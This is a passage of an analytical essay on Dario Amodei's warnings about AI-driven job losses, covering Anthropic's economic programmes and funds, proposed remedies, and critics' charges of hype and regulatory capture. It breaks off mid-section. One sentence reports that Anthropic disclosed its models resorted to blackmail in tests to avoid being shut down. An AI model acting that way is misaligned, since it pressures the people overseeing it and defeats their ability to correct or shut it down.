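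There is evidence that employers cut jobs before AI can do the work. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies that announce AI layoffs whether they have a mature system that can replace the workers. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he says in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) similarly reports that some of the executives who had seen no gain from AI were cutting jobs anyway.

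But this doesn't show that the employers believed a forecast. Forrester suspects that many were simply cutting costs and blaming AI, a practice known as "AI-washing". In *The new corporate alibi*, Jacobs reports that Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, describes such early layoffs as a strategic signal to the markets. Jacobs also reports that employers gave AI as a reason for more than 50,000 planned job cuts in 2025.

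Forecasts like Amodei's are partly to blame if a company dismissed its clerks because it expected AI to replace them. If the company would have dismissed them anyway, his warning did them no harm, though it may have given their employer a more flattering excuse. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these cases, or between Amodei's influence and anyone else's. A finance director who has never heard his warning will still have met plenty of salespeople, presumably including Anthropic's, who promise that AI can cut the payroll.

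Warning everyone at once is a problem because different listeners need different advice. Amodei wants Congress to prepare for job losses and companies to avoid them. The framework advises companies, for example, to retrain people as their roles change and to redesign junior jobs around AI. But a manager who has heard only the forecast might reasonably conclude that it is best to stop hiring junior staff before other companies do.

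### The exchange with Gavin Baker

In August 2026, on the podcast *All-In* and on X, the technology investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of helping to turn Americans against AI, and against data centres in particular, with his warnings. Baker feared that this hostility would hurt AI companies and put America's lead at risk (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026). He asked Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". The disputed messages included the one about mass job displacement, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

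Amodei rarely posts on X, but he answered at length there on 15 August, partly about regulation. On tone, he said his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he pointed to his essays and again blamed gloomy clips.

Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI and that this was a serious problem, but he blamed "a crisis of trust" that went back decades. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Amodei wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He didn't think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would help. He wrote that telling people AI will cure cancer has become a cliché, which most of them find deceptive. He thought "actually curing cancer" would work, so he told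 Baker to criticise AI companies for their undelivered promises instead of their messaging.

Baker and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Amodei was defending what he had written, while Baker was complaining about its effect. An essay can give equal space to cures and unemployment and still leave most readers thinking about unemployment.

Polling gives some support to his diagnosis. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes a CNBC survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, in which more than two-thirds said they did not trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly. More than two-thirds also said this of Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and three other executives. Huang calls the idea that AI will destroy jobs nonsense, so gloomy predictions about jobs cannot be the reason people distrust him. But if frankness won trust, one might expect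 people to trust Amodei more than the others, and the reported figures don't show that they do.

More than 60 percent of Americans oppose AI facilities in their own area, according to another poll cited by Common Dreams. Campaigners object to high electricity bills, heavy water use and the small number of lasting jobs, and these objections don't depend on anything Amodei has said.

Amodei's June essay supports Baker's point. In it he calls hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", and few people have done more than Amodei to put those anxieties into words. If he is right about the source of the hostility, he has probably added to it. He could reply that the anxieties are reasonable and that hiding them would be worse, which is a better defence than saying his messages were balanced.

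Gioino (2026), a milder critic, compares AI with flying in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, and treats Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem as a problem in itself. But airlines don't need to say much about crashes, because public agencies test the aircraft and investigate the accidents. Amodei is asking for such a regulator for AI, and until there is one, people depend much more on what AI companies choose to tell them.

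Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI who says she disagrees with Amodei on most things, thought he was "spot on" about cancer. She added that smarter models won't lead to cures by themselves, because much of the infrastructure needed to develop those cures is still missing. So the benefits Amodei is counting on to restore trust may take years.

A cure for cancer might well make people trust AI companies more, but it wouldn't pay the rent of someone whose job Claude now does. Amodei's favourite criticism of his industry is fair, but it is easier for him to answer than the one about jobs, because he can do so by doing more of what Anthropic already wants to do.

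### What stands behind the words

Anthropic doesn't claim that warning is enough. In an announcement about Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic quoted its president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that the company has "a dual responsibility to understand those effects and to act on them", meaning AI's effects on the economy. These are its main commitments that bear on jobs, together with the founders' personal pledge:

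| Commitment | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, data on how people use Claude | since early 2025 | data rather than money |
| Economic Futures Program, grants and policy forums | mid-2025 | later absorbed into the research fund |
| Economic Policy Framework | June 2026 | proposals to government |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | June 2026 | $200 million |
| Claude Corps, a fellowship for people early in their careers | June 2026 | $150 million |
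| Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | 5% of Anthropic's shares, about $74 billion in late November |
| Founders' pledge | in the October 2026 share filing | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price |

The Economic Index has the longest record. It sorts uses of Claude by occupation and industry, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to build it into public datasets that track changes over many years. The company deserves some credit for publishing results that don't flatter it, such as the finding that most of its business customers were automating tasks. But the Index can show only that people have given a task to Claude, not whether the person who used to do it still has a job.

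Anthropic admits that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story". In its framework, it supports rules that would require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. Anthropic could already ask its larger customers about their staffing and publish the answers.

The research fund pays for trials of policies that might help. Fortune (2026) found few details when Anthropic announced the fund in June, but Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, gives many more. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the money will cover about 7 to 40 projects. Anthropic wants researchers to test apprenticeships for professions in which AI does the junior work, guaranteed jobs for displaced workers, and long-term cash payments that people can live on. It also suggests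 a "fire drill", in which one state rapidly expands its job programmes to see whether they could cope with a real emergency.

These are useful things to find out, and a few thousand displaced workers may get help by taking part. Long trials of income support are valuable because of their length, but one that starts in 2027 might not have final results until the period covered by the job warning is nearly over. To address this, Anthropic asks researchers to publish what they learn along the way.

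Of Anthropic's commitments, Claude Corps most directly pays the kind of people the job warning was about. It is open to adults with less than two years of full-time work experience. Anthropic plans to place 1,000 of them with at least 400 nonprofit organisations for a year each, on a salary of $85,000. The first 100 were due to start in October 2026, with the rest to follow in March and August 2027. The salaries alone come to $85 million, more than half of the budget.

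A thousand one-year jobs are few compared with the forecast job losses, and the fellows' work is to spread the use of Claude. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse", and The Next Web reports that sceptics see the scheme as a way of distributing the product. Both suspicions are natural, but a food bank that gets a year of free help is better off, and the fellow leaves with experience that employers may want.

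In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed a much larger sum, 5 percent of the company's shares, to a new fund. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic gives job losses as an example of what the fund might address and says that "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million for research. It also mentions payments to "specific populations", which could mean displaced workers. Anthropic says that about 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good when the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' gifts are included, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

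So far the fund is a block of shares in a company that Anthropic wholly owns. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic decides how to spend the fund and has announced no timetable. Jobs are one of many possible uses.

The founders' pledge is even looser. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the seven founders held about $99 billion of stock when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. At the offer price in November it was worth $112 billion, and the founders would keep about $28 billion after honouring it. But the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when or to whom they will give the money. They also can't sell most of their shares until well into 2027.

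Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI's founders may feel more urgency than earlier donors did, but he finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The charities preparing for the money work on causes such as extreme poverty and animal welfare. Giving them $112 billion could do enormous good without helping displaced office workers.

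### The proposed remedies

The framework sorts its remedies by how bad unemployment gets. At about 5 percent, Anthropic proposes the investment accounts, training grants, tax breaks for firms that keep their staff, and wage insurance, which tops up the wages of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and pay for basic needs once the benefits run out. If unemployment passes its historical peaks, the government might need a basic income or a public fund that owns part of the AI industry. Amodei adds that money is the smaller part of the problem, since people also need purpose, and he doesn't think policy can provide it.

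Anthropic acknowledges that wage insurance did well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany, and that government retraining has had mixed results. It is least sure what to do in the worst case, for which it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

### Who pays

Nearly all of these remedies would fall to governments. A critic can fairly object that Anthropic collects revenue from automating office work and leaves taxpayers to support the people who used to do it.

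One reason for government to act is the size of the cost. If AI put five million Americans out of work and each needed $30,000 a year, the bill would be $150 billion a year. The Public Benefit Fund, at its late-November value, would last about six months. Only a government can raise that much every year or make every AI company contribute. Anthropic argues in the summary published alongside Amodei's essay that voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds all companies to the same standard. It also says it is willing to help fund the measures it recommends, including some that private firms don't normally pay for.

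The fund would suit displaced workers in one respect: its shares should be worth most if AI spreads quickly and profitably, which is also when the most people are likely to need help. That makes it a little like insurance, but an insurer has to pay out when something goes wrong, and Anthropic has not promised that the fund will.

The framework also argues that the matter should be left to governments because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". This may justify not slowing down alone, but it is a poor reason for a company not to pay displaced workers on its own, since it can do so without slowing down. Its rivals would then have slightly more to spend than it would, but hardly enough to drive it out of business.

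Relying on governments is also awkward for Amodei in particular, because his reason for warning early is that they act slowly. If Congress is that slow, some people will lose their jobs before it acts. Anthropic could use the Public Benefit Fund to help them in the meantime.

In the framework, Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't say how much that is. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a token tax of perhaps 3 percent of revenue. The framework now lists a levy on AI use only as one option for the worst case, and the research agenda says there is too little evidence about who would bear the cost. That is a reasonable concern about a tax, since AI companies might pass it on to their customers, but Anthropic could still set aside the same share of its own revenue. Three percent of its $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is about $500 million,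 more than it has promised to the research fund and Claude Corps combined.

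## The charge that the warnings serve Anthropic's interests

Amodei says he warns of job losses so that people can prepare for them. Many critics think he also has a commercial motive. They have suggested that he may be advertising Claude by making it sound immensely powerful, or frightening governments into passing rules that keep Anthropic's competitors out. A company can want customers without wanting regulation, so evidence for one motive doesn't establish the other.

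### How a warning could sell a product

The warning about job losses is bad news for junior staff, but it also reaches employers who could save money by replacing them. If a firm employs 20 junior analysts at $60,000 a year each, a finance director who believes that AI could replace half of them will start thinking about saving $600,000 a year. Plans that include Claude Cowork start at about $20 a month. Investors may go further and think of all the wages that companies could one day spend on AI instead.

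An early version of the charge appeared in a CNN newsletter on 30 May 2025, two days after the Axios interview. Its writer imagined the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making technology was getting so good it would ruin the world economy. Most people would think he was lying or out of touch, the writer argued, yet they take notice when a technology executive talks this way. The writer called Amodei a salesman and said his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement).

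The soda comparison is a weak argument, because no soda recipe could put an office worker out of a job. The newsletter's better argument is that Amodei gave no research or evidence for his 50 percent figure. It also quotes the labour economist Aaron Sojourner, who thought the scenario of 20 percent unemployment and 10 percent growth would need a "wildly unprecedented" 30 percent jump in labour productivity.

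The arithmetic behind such a figure is simple. If unemployment rises from 4 to 20 percent, 80 of every 100 people in the labor force have jobs, down from 96. For those 80 to produce 10 percent more than the 96 did, each must produce about 32 percent more. Amodei didn't say this would happen in a single year, but even if unemployment took five years to rise and the economy grew 10 percent in each, output per worker would have to grow about 14 percent a year. Sojourner put that growth at 2 to 3 percent a year in the 1980s and 1990s, when offices adopted computers. This is a good reason to doubt the scenario, but it isn't evidence of why Amodei described it.

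The newsletter's account of what AI could do is out of date. Its writer thought that language models could summarise documents and write "dumb emails" but soon hit their limits. Eighteen months later, Claude reviews contracts and writes a large share of Anthropic's own code. The warning looks less like empty boasting now than it did in May 2025, at least in its claims about the technology.

In April 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch", in a column that The Straits Times reprinted as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She cited studies going back to the 1940s which found that admitting the weaknesses of a case makes it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. Someone who volunteers bad news seems honest, so listeners believe the rest of what they say.

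This probably explains some of Anthropic's other disclosures better than it explains the job warning. The company has revealed that its models resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, a defect that would worry any buyer. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* observes that such openness "doesn't seem to have hurt its bottom line". But job losses hurt workers, and a firm that wants to cut its payroll may see them as the whole point of the product. If the job warning is advertising, it works mainly as a boast to such firms about what the product can do.

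Olson also recalled that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model Amodei had worked on, because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. The company later released it, and nothing much happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. She thought Anthropic, then preparing its IPO, had a similar reason to talk up the dangers of its new models.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made a more careful version of the argument in October. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he accepts that the risks may be real and that the people who describe them may mean it. He thinks a warning can also be an advertisement, "intentional or not". He argues that companies that have raised hundreds of billions of dollars need to sell something extraordinarily powerful, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that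 could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he reasons, it can also do routine office tasks such as email.

Serazio allows that the effect may be unintended, so his argument gives no grounds for calling Amodei a liar, and Amodei cannot answer it by showing that he is sincere. The argument's weak point is the step from danger to usefulness, since a virus could wipe out civilisation without being useful to anyone. That step is much easier to justify for jobs, because the ability to do a junior lawyer's work both threatens the junior lawyer and is what Anthropic sells. Serazio's argument therefore applies better to the job warning than to the extinction warnings he was writing about.

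### The graveyard commercial

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an advertisement featuring public fears about AI. The 90-second film, made by the agency Mother London, opens on a burning house. A voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage, with software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another voice wonders who will hit the brakes if necessary, and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. Anthropic showed it during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland, according to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026).

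One person asks what it would mean to work if AI "ends up taking almost all of the jobs". That goes well beyond the half of entry-level office jobs in Amodei's warning, but this is a question from a member of the public, not a forecast. Halfway through, the questions become more hopeful, and the voices ask whether AI could help someone be a better teacher and mother, or find cures. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions".

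In its announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic listed job loss first among the public's concerns and invited people to send in their own questions. It promised to report publicly what it was doing about them and where it might fall short. The company had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users, so the film reflects concerns it had heard from many people.

The reaction was mostly hostile. On 14 July Sam Altman wrote that he "thought this was satire" and had checked the account's name for a misspelling that would give away a fake (NDTV Profit, 2026). Another widely shared post mocked the idea of showing 300 American gravestones for half a second to raise the question of dangerous superintelligence. An Instagram user quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* described the gloom in the first half as Claude's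 business model.

The commercial is the best evidence that Anthropic sees some advantage in being known for worrying about AI, since a company wouldn't buy time during a World Cup match for a message it expected to hurt it. It is much weaker evidence that fear helps sell Claude. Jeff Beer, who covers advertising for Fast Company, thought AI companies were in a bind, because a cheerful advertisement trivialises serious issues and a solemn one seems disingenuous. Many viewers seem to have found Anthropic's commercial disingenuous.

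Anthropic had also run upbeat advertising. Its first brand campaign for Claude, in September 2025, had the slogan "Keep thinking" and presented Claude as a safe aid to solving complex problems, "not a replacement for critical thinking", according to Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025). Serazio, who studied more than 70 AI commercials from recent years, found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If AI companies thought that doom sold AI, their advertising would probably include more of it.

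### Amodei's reply

Emily Chang put the charge to Amodei in June 2026, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. He repeated the job warning, denied that it was "doom marketing", and said he wanted society to respond to the problem. He added that the accusation of cheap marketing was itself cheap marketing. The critics he had in mind included Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

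That is a fair point, since Huang has commercial reasons to want the public calm. But it doesn't answer the charge, because both men could be marketing. Amodei had given a more useful answer in November 2025, when CBS News asked him about the accusation that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater". He said that people could check some of his claims already and that others would depend on the future. The job warning mostly depends on the future, but outsiders can still check whether Anthropic behaves like a company that uses the warning to sell things.

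### Whether the warnings follow the product launches

The CNN newsletter noted that Amodei spoke to Axios days after Anthropic released a major update to Claude. If he used the warning to advertise new products, it should appear near launches more often than it would by chance.

Chance allows a good deal. Anthropic has launched a new model or an important product roughly every six weeks, or 42 days. The week before a launch and the week after it make up 14 of those days, so a statement made on a random date has about a one in three chance of falling within a week of a launch. Amodei gave or repeated the job warning on these five prominent occasions:

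| Job warning | Nearest launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Axios interview, 28 May 2025 | Claude 4, 22 May | 6 days after |
| Public event, 17 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | 12 days before |
| CBS interview, 16 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 8 days before |
| January essay, 26 January 2026 | Plug-ins for Cowork, 30 January | 4 days before |
| Bloomberg interview, 10 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 1 day after |

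Three of the five warnings came within a week of a launch. If each had a one-in-three chance of doing so, one or two would be expected, and three or more would occur by chance about 21 percent of the time. Anthropic considered one of the launches, the Cowork plug-ins, a fairly minor update. Without it, the count drops to two, and at least two would occur by chance about 54 percent of the time. Neither result is unusual enough to show a pattern.

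Five cases are very few, and a different list of warnings or launches would give a different count. Even a strong pattern would have an innocent explanation, because companies offer their chief executives to reporters when they have something to announce, and reporters then ask about whatever is most alarming. Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting Claude. Bloomberg's film must have taken some time to make, and Bloomberg presumably helped decide when to release it.

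Sales figures are another rough check. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). It grew by about $1.6 billion in the two months before the job warning and about $1.5 billion in the two months after. Growth did not visibly jump, though the warning may have brought in customers who would otherwise have stayed away.

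The public probably heard more from Anthropic about AI's dangers in the third quarter of 2026 than ever before. The quarter began with the graveyard commercial, and Amodei appealed for AI to be slowed down shortly before it ended. Revenue grew by about 45 percent over those three months, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers poor by the company's standards. He blames models that customers disliked and strong competition from OpenAI. If he is right, businesses choose AI largely by how well it works, and warnings make little difference to them.

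### What the warnings have cost

A costly signal is a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make, so it supports what the speaker says. Talking about job losses is not itself a sacrifice, so the question is whether Anthropic has given anything up.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the most obvious possible example of the company acting against its commercial interests. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. It did not sell a model of the same class to the general public until 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of sales to everyone else, at a time when its rivals were a few months behind at most.

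That is a real sacrifice, but an insincere company might have made it too. Holding Mythos back made it famous, as Olson's comparison with GPT-2 suggests. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it appears. Anthropic has since admitted to investors that it underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company short of computing power loses less by limiting access to a demanding model. Still, Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, so Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019.

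Anthropic held back Mythos over concerns about hacking, so that decision is also little evidence that the job warning is sincere. The same is true of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon and its decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic has made no comparable sacrifice over employment, such as holding back an office agent to give clerks time to retrain. A critic can therefore accept that Amodei is sincere about cyberattacks and still doubt that he is sincere about job losses.

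### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that Amodei's outspokenness carries some commercial risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, lists his reputation among the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors. The company's stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

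The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic told investors its executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, people in the industry and regulators. The company thought officials might respond by opening investigations, enforcing rules selectively, treating it badly in government purchasing, or making visa decisions that affect its staff. A chief executive who wanted only to sell software would have good reason to avoid such trouble.

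An article on the site The State of AI distinguishes this prospectus from Amodei's speeches. It argues that for years Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk and benefited commercially, because the subject set it apart from its rivals. In a prospectus, however, a company can be liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy its shares.

But liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, however unlikely. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. So the prospectus shows that Anthropic and its lawyers thought Amodei's statements might harm the business, but not that the statements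 have cost the company more than they have earned it.

Anthropic's prospectus offers a good test of whether the company uses fear to sell shares, because it is written for people who may buy them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, however, thinks that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Both can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than Anthropic's usual ones. Amodei has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, whereas Mowshowitz found only brief, vague mentions of existential risk in the filing.

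Anthropic would probably not have toned down its warnings for investors if it believed that doom attracted them. Amodei's wording on jobs also softened before the IPO. One passage in the prospectus does fit Serazio's argument. The warning of economic disruption appears in the same sentence as a mention of AI's "incredible economic value", so a reader who believes in the disruption has a reason to believe in the value.

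### A useful warning can still be true

Even if the job warning helps Anthropic, it might still be sincere and accurate. A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof will leak by winter stands to gain from being believed. The homeowner would be wise to get a second opinion, but the roofer's interest in the job doesn't show that the roof is sound.

A warning is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes if he has an interest in giving it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Amodei expects heavy job losses and that he doesn't, and that Amodei would be 90 percent likely to give the warning if he expected them. If he had nothing to gain from a false alarm, he might be only 10 percent likely to give it without believing it, so hearing it should raise the listener's confidence that he expects them from 50 to 90 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1)). If the warning's value as advertising made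 him 60 percent likely to give it without believing it, hearing it should raise that confidence only to 60 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

The numbers are invented, but they show why the hype charge can make Amodei's warning weaker evidence that office jobs are in danger without making it evidence that they are safe. The listener needs other evidence, such as what employers are doing.

Amodei's old Slack messages about joblessness offer a little, since he reportedly wrote them at OpenAI, before he had Claude to sell.

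### Huang's three-part charge

Suspicion that Amodei wants to shut out competitors arose soon after his job warning. On the podcast *All-In* in May 2025, David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "trying to grab headlines" with the most sensational version of concerns that might be legitimate, including job losses. He thought Anthropic had an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), and he later called it regulatory capture.

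Two weeks after the Axios interview, a reporter in Paris asked Jensen Huang about Amodei's forecast. Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and attributed three beliefs to him, as Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, reported:

1. AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it.
2. AI is so expensive that nobody else should build it.
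3. AI is so powerful that it will put everybody out of work, which is supposedly why Anthropic alone should build it.

Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Amodei responded much more angrily in July, when on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast he called the idea that he wants to control the whole industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

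Huang produced no statement in which Amodei said any of this, so Amodei was entitled to object. The first two points do have some basis, though. Amodei argues that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which is close to wanting Anthropic in front. He also says AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. But he describes this as a problem, and says it is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive.

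In August 2026 Gavin Baker, the investor who accused Amodei of turning the public against AI, gave an account closer to Huang's. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not denied it. The claim is weak evidence either way because there is no recording or named witness.

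Huang's third point, about jobs, is the weakest. Amodei spoke of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, far fewer than everyone's. More importantly, the job warning gives a government very little reason to grant Anthropic a monopoly. Limiting who may build AI makes some sense if the fear is that careless companies will build dangerous systems. But a law firm that can replace its trainees with Claude will do so whether or not other companies may sell a similar product. A monopolist might charge more, so fewer firms would automate, but Amodei has never recommended that as a way to protect workers.

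### The dispute over regulatory capture

Sacks made the fullest case that Anthropic wants rules that suit its own interests. In October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have begun with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be open about safety and protects whistleblowers.

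In August 2026 Sacks criticised Amodei's proposal for a federal regulator that would test the most capable models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that China would win the race, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that, according to this theory, Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which removes competition from start-ups and from open-source models that anyone can download.

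The economics behind this is sound. A compliance cost that stays the same becomes trivial as a company grows.

 

If a safety audit cost $20 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its annual revenue on it, based on the $65 billion it was on course for in August. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, contrasts audits with legal liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic much more. It criticizes Amodei's September essay for not mentioning liability. It also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent, because the board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

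Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, and others cover only the most advanced models. Under such a rule, the start-up with $50 million pays nothing, but the exemption helps less once a challenger begins to succeed. If the limit were $500 million, a company with revenue of $600 million would spend about 3 percent of that revenue on the audit, still a hundred times the share Anthropic would spend.

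Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". If the bill protected large AI companies from small ones, the other large companies should have welcomed it too. Anthropic might still gain more than OpenAI from rules that require what Anthropic already does, but that would be an advantage over another large company rather than over start-ups.

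Testing before release could also hurt Anthropic more than most, because a company that launches something every six weeks would join Sacks's queue more often than one that launches once a year. But Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it waited, while a newcomer would have nothing to sell. Kahn points out that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't always lead to regulatory capture. Whether it would here depends on who does the testing, how long it takes and who is exempt.

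The critics have a stronger point about the choice of testers. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of organisation that should work inside AI companies. Sacks replied that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, there is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest, and a government that adopted the scheme would be wise to choose the evaluators itself.

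In September Sacks proposed a test. If OpenAI and Anthropic thought their unreleased models were dangerous, he wrote, they should slow down without first demanding regulation. If they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", as The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported. Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly meets this test, since the company acted alone. But it still wants Congress to impose a longer wait on everyone, which a company could want either to gain an advantage or because it fears its rivals will overtake it if it stops.

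### Taxes and licences

Nearly all of this dispute is about safety rules. The job warning supports different policies, such as wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits and a tax on AI companies, which would give Anthropic little advantage over competitors. A licensing requirement can keep a rival out of the market, whereas Amodei's 3 percent token tax would fall on every AI company, including his own.

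Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz, so a 3 percent levy on revenue would take more than a quarter of that profit unless the company raised prices to cover the tax. Its prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, Hindustan Times reported. The tax might even help some of its competitors. A company that runs a free open-source model on its own computers pays the developer nothing for each use, so there would be no revenue to tax.

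A critic could reply that voters who fear for their jobs may support any regulator that promises to restrain AI, including one that licenses models. Amodei credits the public backlash with making politicians more willing to act. One of Anthropic's proposals on jobs might also protect established companies. Anthropic would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, and such rules could preserve companies' market positions when Anthropic already had hundreds of thousands of business customers. But it would be strange to plan for that possible benefit, because it depends on an economic crisis that may never come and ordinary licensing would bring it sooner.

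### The critics' own interests

Huang and Sacks also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it gains when there are more of them and when they build faster. On the day Huang criticised Amodei in Paris, Nvidia announced a partnership with the French start-up Mistral and promised to relieve Europe's chip shortage. It had more than 20 "AI factories" in development in Europe. Anthropic also supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia sales. Big Technology links Amodei's call for those limits to an earlier public rebuke from Huang.

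Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. Investors in young technology companies generally do better when those companies face fewer rules. Sacks has also influenced government policy as the White House's AI adviser and later as chair of the president's council of science advisers. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

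Like Amodei's interests, these are a reason to check the claims they favor, but they don't make false Huang's claim that AI will create plenty of jobs or Sacks's claim that testing would hand victory to China. Huang's interests are also less clear than they were. He calls Anthropic's warnings nonsense, but Nvidia bought shares in the company at the time of its IPO and now benefits if it succeeds.

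## Whether his message on jobs changed with the audience

Since his original warning in May 2025, Amodei has talked about AI and jobs to television viewers, reporters, policymakers and investors, and he has not always sounded equally worried. In May 2026 he gave a hopeful account of the future of work while sharing a stage with the head of a large bank. Some reporters concluded that he was backing away from his forecast because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. These are the main statements in order:

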